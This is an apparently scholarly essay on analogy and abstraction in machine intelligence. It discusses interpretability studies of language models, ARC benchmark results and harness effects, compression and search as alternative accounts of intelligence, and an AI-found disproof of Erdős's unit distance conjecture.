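Chen and colleagues also wrote a program, ConceptSIR, that prompts the models for more possible sources. It prompts Gemini for several things the grids might depict, then for related ideas, much as Copycat lets one concept slip into another. GPT-5.2 turns each idea into code, and the program checks the code against the examples and prompts for corrections. ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mostly because the models had done badly on them. One puzzle required the idea of beads falling into a container, which GPT-5.2 had produced only once in 12 attempts. The models could often use a source that they rarely produced without help, which is roughly what Gick and Holyoak found in students.

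### Arithmetic with words

Test scores only show what a model gets right. Researchers can also look inside the network, which represents each word as a long list of numbers, or *vector*. Each vector marks a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts end up near each other.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made a surprising property of these vectors famous:

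king − man + woman ≈ queen

The difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so one can complete "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. Lewis and Mitchell left four-word analogies out of their tests because they thought word vectors made such analogies easy for language models.

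Vector arithmetic is a very simple sort of analogy, with one relation and two pairs of words. It can't represent who does what to whom, since the vectors for "dog", "chased" and "cat" have the same sum whichever animal does the chasing. A system that makes richer analogies needs some way to represent a role, such as chaser, separately from whatever fills it.

### Roles in a large model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something like this in Llama3-70B, a large model whose internal workings are open to anyone. They gave it sequences of random words (strictly, of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words). For example:

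lamp fig lamp, tin oak tin, sea pan …

The missing word is "sea", because each group has the form ABA. Other problems used the form ABB, which would make the answer here "pan". Llama was right 95 percent of the time. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds that do the work in turn:

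1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third word of each group with the two before it. The second "lamp" matches the first word, so the heads mark it as an A. The mark carries the role and leaves out the lamp.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look back at how the earlier groups ended. Both ended with an A, so they predict another A.
3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word has the role of A in the present group, and find "sea".

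To test this, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. For example, "lamp" comes last in both "lamp fig lamp" and "fig lamp lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. The researchers copied the internal activity at that point from one prompt into the other. The model switched to the other rule and moved towards "pan" as its answer, as it should have if the heads had stored the word's role. Nothing should have changed if they had stored the word itself. This is much stronger evidence than a test score, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect.

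Penn and colleagues compared human reasoning to a physical symbol system. Llama seems to have learned a small system of this kind from text.

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, are more sceptical about how much we can learn about people from a language model. They compare it to an aeroplane, which flies but not like a bird. They take their requirements for a model of structure-mapping from Gentner's theory. The heads in Llama keep track of roles, as the theory requires. But ABA involves only one relation, sameness, so the experiment can't show whether Llama has anything like the preference for connected systems of relations that the theory also requires.

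### A map between two small worlds

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied analogies between whole sets of things. They trained tiny networks, with one layer and one attention head, on an invented world containing two sets of things. Each thing in one set had a counterpart in the other with the same relations to its neighbours. The network learned the relations within each set and most of the counterparts, then had to name a counterpart it had never been shown, which it could work out only from the pattern of relations.

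The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to combine them (Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, so Alice is Carol's grandmother), and only later learned the analogy. Minegishi and colleagues found two components behind the analogy.

The first is aligned geometry. At the start of training, the vectors for the two sets were scattered. By the end, the sets had much the same shape, with each thing in the position corresponding to its counterpart's. The researchers tracked this change using *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. It fell well before the network began to get the analogies right.

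The second is a map that the network learns and applies by addition. The question includes a special symbol, *f*, which means "give the counterpart". An attention head brings in the vector of the thing in question, and the network adds the vector of *f*:

counterpart ≈ thing + *f*

This is the same arithmetic as in the king and queen example, except that the two sets first had to take on the same shape, which they did because their relations matched.

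The ability never appeared when there were only 100 kinds of relation, presumably because too many things then had similar relations. In some networks it appeared and later vanished. Larger networks weren't reliably better at it, partly because of training settings.

The evidence from large models is more limited. Minegishi and colleagues gave similar puzzles to two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models' representations of counterparts moved closer together from layer to layer, and the right answer became more likely at about the same point. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational. The symbol *f* also indicates that there is an analogy to make, much like the hint in the tumour experiments.

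### Why a chair might be furniture

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of how training could bring vectors together. Its example is a model that learns three facts: a chair is for resting, a sofa is for resting, and a sofa is furniture. The question is whether the model will then infer that a chair is furniture.

A proof for a very simplified network shows that whether it reasons by analogy depends on the order in which it learns facts. If the network first learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting, it gives them similar internal vectors. When it then learns that a sofa is furniture, it applies this to anything with a similar vector, and so concludes that a chair is furniture too. If it learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns what a sofa is for, the two vectors stay dissimilar, and the network doesn't draw that conclusion even though it has learned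 all three facts.

In small networks trained on invented facts, the good order led to the right conclusion every time and the bad order less than 1 percent of the time. The effect was weaker but still clear when Xu and colleagues further trained existing language models. Llama-3-1B scored 86 percent with the good order and 53 percent with the bad one, and Qwen-3-8B scored 75 and 34 percent. These models' original training data already included text about chairs and sofas, so a weaker effect is to be expected.

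Xu and colleagues call this analogical reasoning and consider it consistent with Gentner's theory. It seems closer to categorisation, because a chair and a sofa share a property and no system of relations has to match. Their account may explain a great deal of near transfer in language models, but not how a model would apply a story about a general's army to a problem about a doctor's rays.

### Telling a rule from a memory

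To show that a model used an analogy rather than its memory, we would want evidence that it answers correctly where a remembered answer would be wrong, and that an internal representation of the relation produces its answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could check what GPT-3's training text contained. Li and Webb (2026) avoided this problem in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

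In some versions of the training, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could get every answer right by memorizing each word's role, without learning anything about sameness. Li and Webb reversed the roles for the test, so a network that had memorized them would get the answers wrong, while one that had learned the rule would still get them right.

When every word had had a fixed role, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words did almost perfectly on ordinary problems but failed the reversed test. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed it, a difference that an ordinary test could not have revealed.

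Li and Webb also looked inside the network by swapping its internal marker for rule A with the one for rule B and counting how often it switched to the other rule's answer. The network almost never switched when trained on 200 examples and always did when trained on 100,000. With the same 100 words, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the switch rate from 5 to 95 percent. Some networks trained on few words first used a shortcut based on simple statistics and developed the marker only after much longer training.

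The design of the network mattered much less than the variety of its training data, and the same signs appeared in networks without attention heads. Li and Webb found heads that mark roles, as Yang and colleagues had in Llama. Instead of the other two kinds of head, they found a single operation that rotates the network's internal vectors so that the right word ends up where the output is read. Networks seem to be able to do the same simple analogy in more than one way.

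It is clear whether these small networks use analogy or memory, and which one they use depends on their training. For large models, the evidence is fragmentary. Llama3-70B has an internal mechanism that passes a causal test, but only on about the simplest kind of analogy. GPT-5.4 has impressive scores, but outside researchers can't run the same test on it because OpenAI keeps its internal workings private.

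Both sides of the argument about GPT-3 may have been partly right if large models learn the way Li and Webb's networks did, though nobody has shown that they do. The alphabet nearly always appears in one order, so a model can learn that d follows c as a fact about those two letters, which is useless when the order changes. Sameness occurs in text with every kind of word, so a model gains little from remembering particular words.

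## What do the ARC puzzles show about abstraction in machines?

Every ABA puzzle depends on the same relation, so a network can practise it on thousands of examples. A harder test of abstraction would have a different rule in each puzzle and only a few examples to infer it from. François Chollet introduced such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), along with the definition of intelligence it is based on.

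### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so they are probably good at learning. A chess program may play even better only because its developers built in knowledge of chess or trained it on millions of games. With enough of either, developers can give a program as much skill as they like. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training.

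He measures these by the lengths of computer programs. *H*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. *H*(*x* | *y*) is small if *y* already contains most of *x*. The *solution* to a task is the shortest program that does well enough on the test.

*Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system already has before training:

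*P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | starting system)] / *H*(solution)

*Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither do repetitions of something it has already learned. Summed over all the steps of training:

*E* = Σ [*H*(solution | system so far) − *H*(solution | system so far, new data)] / *H*(solution)

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples:

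*GD* = *H*(solution | best training program, starting system) / *H*(solution)

Chollet gives an example in which the shortest program for the training examples fails the test. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is that everything above zero is true, but this mislabels the test point −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Any abstraction carries the same risk, because the learner has to decide which details to drop before seeing the next case.

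The full formula is:

*Intelligence* = average over tasks of [ *v* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *v* is the value of reaching the required skill at a task. The sum covers every course of training that gets the system to that skill, and *p* is the probability of each.

Suppose a solution is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 bits of it, gets 300 from training and faces a generalisation difficulty of 400 bits, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. Another starts with 600 bits, gets 300 from training and faces a difficulty of 100, so its ratio is 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. Both systems solve the task, but the first scores about seven times as high.

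Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide and doesn't claim it is the only valid one. The definition doesn't specify what makes a system efficient, so a high score on his test supports the core claim only if abstraction produced the score.

### One puzzle, four rules

Each ARC puzzle, like the ARCANA puzzles modelled on them, has about three example pairs of grids and a new grid to transform. Grids can be up to 30 by 30, each cell is one of ten colours, and the solver has to get every cell right. Chollet limits the puzzles to knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry.

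ARC is hard even for people, so *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles in the same format, grouped under 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In one puzzle, the first grid of each example pair contains several coloured shapes at different heights, and the second is the same grid without the highest and lowest shapes. The solver is then given a new grid with different shapes and has to remove the highest and lowest ones, whatever the size, colour or number of the shapes.

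*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that people and three AI models gave for such puzzles. The models received each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number standing for a colour. For the puzzle above, one person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly the same rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples.

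Gemini's rule is also an abstraction, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colours. Recolouring the puzzle could break Gemini's rule without affecting the person's.

When 480 puzzles were given to the models as numbers, o3 got 77 percent right, Gemini 66 percent and Claude 60 percent, while people got 73 percent. The best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. When the researchers showed the puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell to 6 percent, or 29 percent if it could write and run code. Many of the models' rules were still the intended ones, but they had trouble applying them, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from numbers and understated their ability to abstract from images.

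The rule a model states might not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' stated rules with their answers, and the two agreed in over 90 percent of the cases examined. However, the models they tested date from 2025, and today's are much stronger.

Another way to detect a shortcut is to test the same rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids. They tested only models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right but solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. That second figure would be about 63 percent if the model got either all or none of a puzzle's grids right, and about 1 percent if each answer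 had an independent 63 percent chance of being right. So the model seems to find a dependable rule for some puzzles and a rule that works only some of the time for many others. It did best with the concept "center", at 83 percent, and worst with "count", at 33 percent.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. In one of their puzzles the solver recolours lines inside a container, and in another the solver removes coloured cells between two lines. People would probably see both as puzzles about one thing being inside another. The models' vectors mostly grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects, with recolouring in one group and removal in another. The models therefore abstracted across puzzles that look quite different, but not in the way the designers had in mind.

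### From 20 percent to 91 percent

Some high scores on ARC required little abstraction by the machine. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series and which Chollet co-founded to promote it, describes an early example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, so its author had done most of the abstraction by choosing the operations.

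Language models were slower to improve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, their scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, a preview of o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles.

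The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts the average person's accuracy at 76 percent on the first test and 60 percent on the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best AI score of 3 percent on the second test.

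The yearly competition has since moved to ARC-AGI-2. Entrants' programs must run offline on limited hardware, and the final puzzles are secret. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026, and that four teams passed 85 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner. Outside the competition, ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

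Practice probably explains part of this rise. The foundation notes that a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. It suspects that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC data, but we don't know how much the data helped. Under Chollet's formula, such practice adds to prior knowledge and reduces generalisation difficulty, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

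Small, specialised systems can also do surprisingly well. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The network is tiny by current standards and presumably can't do much else.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects that each puzzle has one correct answer and provides everything needed to find it, so the solver never has to explore.

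### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, requires exploration. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, and has to discover what each of these does. The prompt contains only a statement that the model is playing a game and the sentence "Your goal is to win," with no explanation of what counts as winning.

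An agent can work this out in steps. Suppose a game shows a small square, some walls and a hollow frame.

1. The agent presses each key and compares the grid before and after. If the square moves, the agent probably controls it.
2. It guesses what would count as success. The frame is the same size as the square, so perhaps the square belongs inside it.
3. It moves the square into the frame. If the game goes on to the next level, the guess survives. If nothing happens, the agent looks for another.
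4. The next level has two frames of different colours, and only the one that matches the square works. The agent revises its idea of the goal from "reach a frame" to "reach the matching frame".

Inferring the goal this way requires abstraction, because the agent has to find what the winning positions share. The designers help by making the first level easy. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts, so a player may win by chance and reason backwards from the win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

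Several research teams have built these steps into their systems. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against every move so far, and uses it to plan. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent submits a prediction with each batch of moves, so each batch also tests that prediction.

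In these games, the prompt gives the agent its final goal, which is to win, and the agent only has to discover what winning involves. Success is therefore good evidence that abstraction helps an agent identify a goal, but weak evidence that abstraction gives an agent new goals of its own.

The scoring penalises blind trial and error. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent finishes it in *a* actions, the agent scores (*h* / *a*)², up to a limit slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

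At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it without training, which is the basis for the claim that people can solve all the games. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

The best model score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, both of which came out after the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent two weeks later.

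### Astra's shorthand

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but its score depended on the *harness*, the software that passes a model observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness used for every model and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its private reasoning between moves.

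With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who finished the level. Astra couldn't have done this by trying moves at random, and it is unlikely to have memorised the games because they were not public.

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. In one game, clicking on certain cells changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and Astra wrote plans such as this:

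extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

The numbers 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by colour, and the note lists three changes to make in order. Another note, "14+=(59,11)", records the location of the control that apparently lengthens mechanism 14. In a game about carrying things, Astra wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. The screen has 4,096 cells, and these notes leave out nearly all of them but keep the objects that matter, the relations between them and the effects of each action.

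ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic models of the games. They are more direct evidence of abstraction than a score is, because we can read what the model kept. Astra also had to rely on the notes, because the standard harness discards its private reasoning after each move.

A third harness let Astra write and run code, and Astra turned its rules into programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

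The newer GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, though again not with the standard harness. Faisal reports these scores, and ARC Prize gives those for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a milestone but doesn't consider the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and fixed goals. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require inventing new ideas.

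### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness held its models back. The harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

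Memory may matter even more than reasoning at length. With preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the standard harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Constantin also warns against the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

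In people, working memory is the main rival explanation for the link between analogy and other abilities, and it is hard to change in an experiment. In a model, researchers can change the memory without changing the rest of the network. Changing Astra's memory raised its score at maximum effort from 62.7 to 98.6 percent, though its ability to find rules stayed the same. Scores therefore depend on memory as well as abstraction, and a model with a low score may be forming abstractions and then losing them.

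A harness can also supply the abstractions. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. The harness presumably contained a strategy that suited the first game. This is a reason for caution about results on the public games, such as the 85.1 percent that *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 99 percent that Zeng and colleagues report for two Claude models. Zeng and colleagues also reran the low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

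Preserving a model's own reasoning seems fairer because it adds no knowledge of the games. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Chollet as accepting that companies may use different settings if they clearly report them and the cost.

Competitors disagree about how much their own engineering contributed. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which later won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, found that hand-made tools hurt performance and that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting them see images. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3, both on the public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs separately, and another inspects and revises their answers. For the games, the agent tries short batches of moves and keeps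 files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Other parts compress the model to fit the hardware or make it run faster. Frieder concludes that many parts contributed and none was decisive on its own.

Much of what Frieder lists serves to run a large language model on a small computer, and the model still has to come up with the rules. So the list may not count against the core claim, under which one ability should matter more than the rest. A better test would be to weaken the model's ability to find rules while leaving its memory, speed and tools alone, and see how far its score fell.

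## Could something other than analogy be the core of intelligence?

Even if finding rules is essential for solving ARC puzzles, it might not be the core of intelligence. It might be a by-product of something more basic, such as compressing data or searching through possibilities. People might also succeed mostly because of what they learn from one another, or intelligence might have no core.

### Understanding as compression

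On one view, understanding something means compressing it, that is, finding a shorter description from which one can recover the original.

Suppose someone has to record groups of words such as "lamp fig lamp", "tin oak tin" and "sea pan sea". If the vocabulary has 1,024 words, picking one out takes 10 bits, or yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each group therefore takes 30 bits. But the third word always repeats the first, so anyone who states that rule once can leave out every third word. If the rule takes 40 bits to state, the lengths for *n* groups are:

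Without the rule: 30*n* bits

With the rule: 40 + 20*n* bits

For three groups, stating the rule takes more bits than it saves. It breaks even at four groups and saves 960 bits on a hundred. The rule is also an abstraction, since it keeps the relation that the groups share and drops the lamps and figs.

An analogy can shorten a description too. Someone who already has a description of the solar system can describe much of the atom by listing substitutions: the nucleus for the sun, an electron for a planet, charge for mass. In the notation Chollet uses, *H*(atom | solar system) is smaller than *H*(atom).

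Prediction is nearly equivalent to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a word that the predictor gave a probability of *p*, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. A model that has learned the rule above gives the third word a probability close to 1, so encoding that word takes almost no bits. Training a language model to predict text is therefore also training it to compress text. Language models are the best evidence for this view, because they learned to make analogies and do much else, even though their developers trained them mainly to predict and did not design them to make analogies.

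Compression could also explain when a mind will form an abstraction, which the analogy view does not. It would explain why Li and Webb's networks memorised each word's role when the vocabulary was small but learned the rule when it was large. A list of roles takes about one bit per word, so it grows with the vocabulary, while the rule stays the same length.

Defenders of analogy can reply that compression is a standard for judging descriptions, not a way of finding them, so a mind still needs some practical way to look for short ones. Comparing cases is one way, and it worked for the students who compared the general's story with the fire chief's. Compression also covers savings that involve neither shared relations nor insight, such as Morse code's use of a single dot for *e* because the letter is common.

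Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that tackles the ARC grid puzzles using compression and search, without a neural network. It runs an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying the more promising candidates, to find the programs that best compress the examples. It guides this search with pattern-matchers for the kind of basic ideas that Chollet assumes everyone has.

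AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. These scores are far below the 2026 winner's but high for their cost. Another version of the program rediscovered equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

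A program that fits every example in a puzzle is an abstraction. But finding one this way doesn't require remembering an earlier situation and mapping it onto the puzzle, so AlexNot is a better argument against analogy than against abstraction.

### Search and computing power

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, described problem-solving as search through a *problem space*, which consists of the possible states of the problem and the moves between them. The solver looks for a series of moves that ends at the goal. With ten possible moves at each of six steps, there are a million series to consider, so solvers need rules of thumb for choosing moves that look promising.

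The AI researcher Richard Sutton used the history of AI to support the case for search in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described how researchers in chess, Go and other fields kept building their own understanding of the subject into their programs, and how general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, kept overtaking those programs. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that a variant of the first successful Go algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games.

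Search can also find things that people would probably never think of. An AI system discovered faster ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers). *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the system a "combinatorial search engine" for spaces too vast and unstructured for human intuition.

But Sutton's lesson is about how to build an intelligent machine, not what its intelligence consists of. Llama's components for keeping track of roles came from large-scale learning and not from human design, as Sutton would expect, but what they do is also what a theory of analogy would predict.

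A search also depends on how the solver describes the problem. Someone who thinks of Duncker's tumour puzzle as a choice between strong and weak rays can try every strength without finding the answer. The general's story adds a new kind of move, dividing the force, which makes the search easy.

More computing should make up for the lack of a good source for an analogy if search is the core of intelligence, but if analogy is the core, extra attempts should help little until the right source is found. OpenAI's o3 made a real gain on ARC by using extra computing, though the computing was expensive.

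### Where did an AI's proof come from?

A mathematical discovery from May 2026 is a good test case because experts have checked it and discussed where its main idea came from. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced dots gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős showed that a square grid gives more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. The term added to 1 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same was true of any arrangement.

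He was wrong. A model that OpenAI describes as a general-purpose reasoning model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs, where *ε* stays the same however many dots there are. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed *ε* above zero refutes the conjecture, however small it is.

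The construction starts from Erdős's grid. A dot well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1. Replacing 25 with a number that is a sum of two squares in more ways gives more pairs of dots at the same distance.

One can also treat each dot as a number of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The number of pairs then depends on how numbers factor in this system, and one could try many other number systems. The obvious way to do this, choosing one system and taking larger and larger sets of dots from it, just gives Erdős's result again, as explained by Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who discussed the proof. It therefore gives no sign that changing the system helps.

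The model instead used an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems, but kept the same primes and the same bound on the size of the numbers throughout. Mathematicians already knew how to build suitable sequences and had used them to design codes and pack spheres.

This looks like analogy, because the new construction keeps the relations that made the grid work and replaces the number system in which they hold. Thomas Bloom calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. Melanie Matchett Wood sees it as a reminder that powerful things often happen when mathematicians apply ideas from one field to another.

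It also looks like search. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that it went quickly through a vast number of ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of using increasingly complicated systems but found the prospect daunting. He suggests that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people can. Scientific American points out that few people would have followed such a tedious path without some hint of success, but that the drawbacks of trial and error are different for a language model.

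The model carried a technique over from another field, but only after a long search. The two accounts are compatible if much of that search was through possible analogies.

Timothy Gowers proposes a measure of difficulty that brings in compression as well. Imagine giving experts the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly:

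2^*k* + *t*

The first term is there because experts without the hints could try every possible string of *k* bits. Ten missing bits mean 1,024 strings, and twenty mean over a million. For the Erdős problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest increasingly complex number systems. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, because the literature already contained many of the ideas.

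Analogy has no special place in this measure, though Gowers would adjust it for hints that are short but surprising, such as those from a distant field. The measure suggests that an analogy is valuable because it reduces the amount of search needed, and that a machine that can search for long enough can rely less on good judgement about which analogies to try.

People did well once they had the hint. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin soon found an even better arrangement, and he, Bloom and others used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems. Wood thinks the same experts could have found the counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time, but had no particular reason to look for one. The students with the tumour puzzle were in much the same position.

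We can't tell from a single success how often such leaps fail. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published shortly before this discovery, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

The later and more important proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis seems to fit the same pattern, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis can't yet serve as a test, because its author released millions of lines of computer-checkable code without a readable account of the ideas (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

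### Learning from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because they learn from one another and each generation adds a little to what it inherits. A clever person stranded in the Arctic without this knowledge would have to invent the snow house, the seal harpoon and the blubber lamp before running out of food. European explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably.

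Henrich's best evidence is techniques that work even though their users don't know why. People in the Amazon remove the cyanide from bitter manioc through a series of steps that takes days. They can follow the recipe without knowing about the poison. The recipe could have developed through small accidental improvements that others copied, with very little abstraction or analogy by anyone.

The unit distance proof also supports this view, because the model relied on mathematics that people had spent decades writing down. Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier work. An isolated mind with the same talent for analogy would have had no number theory to apply to the problem.

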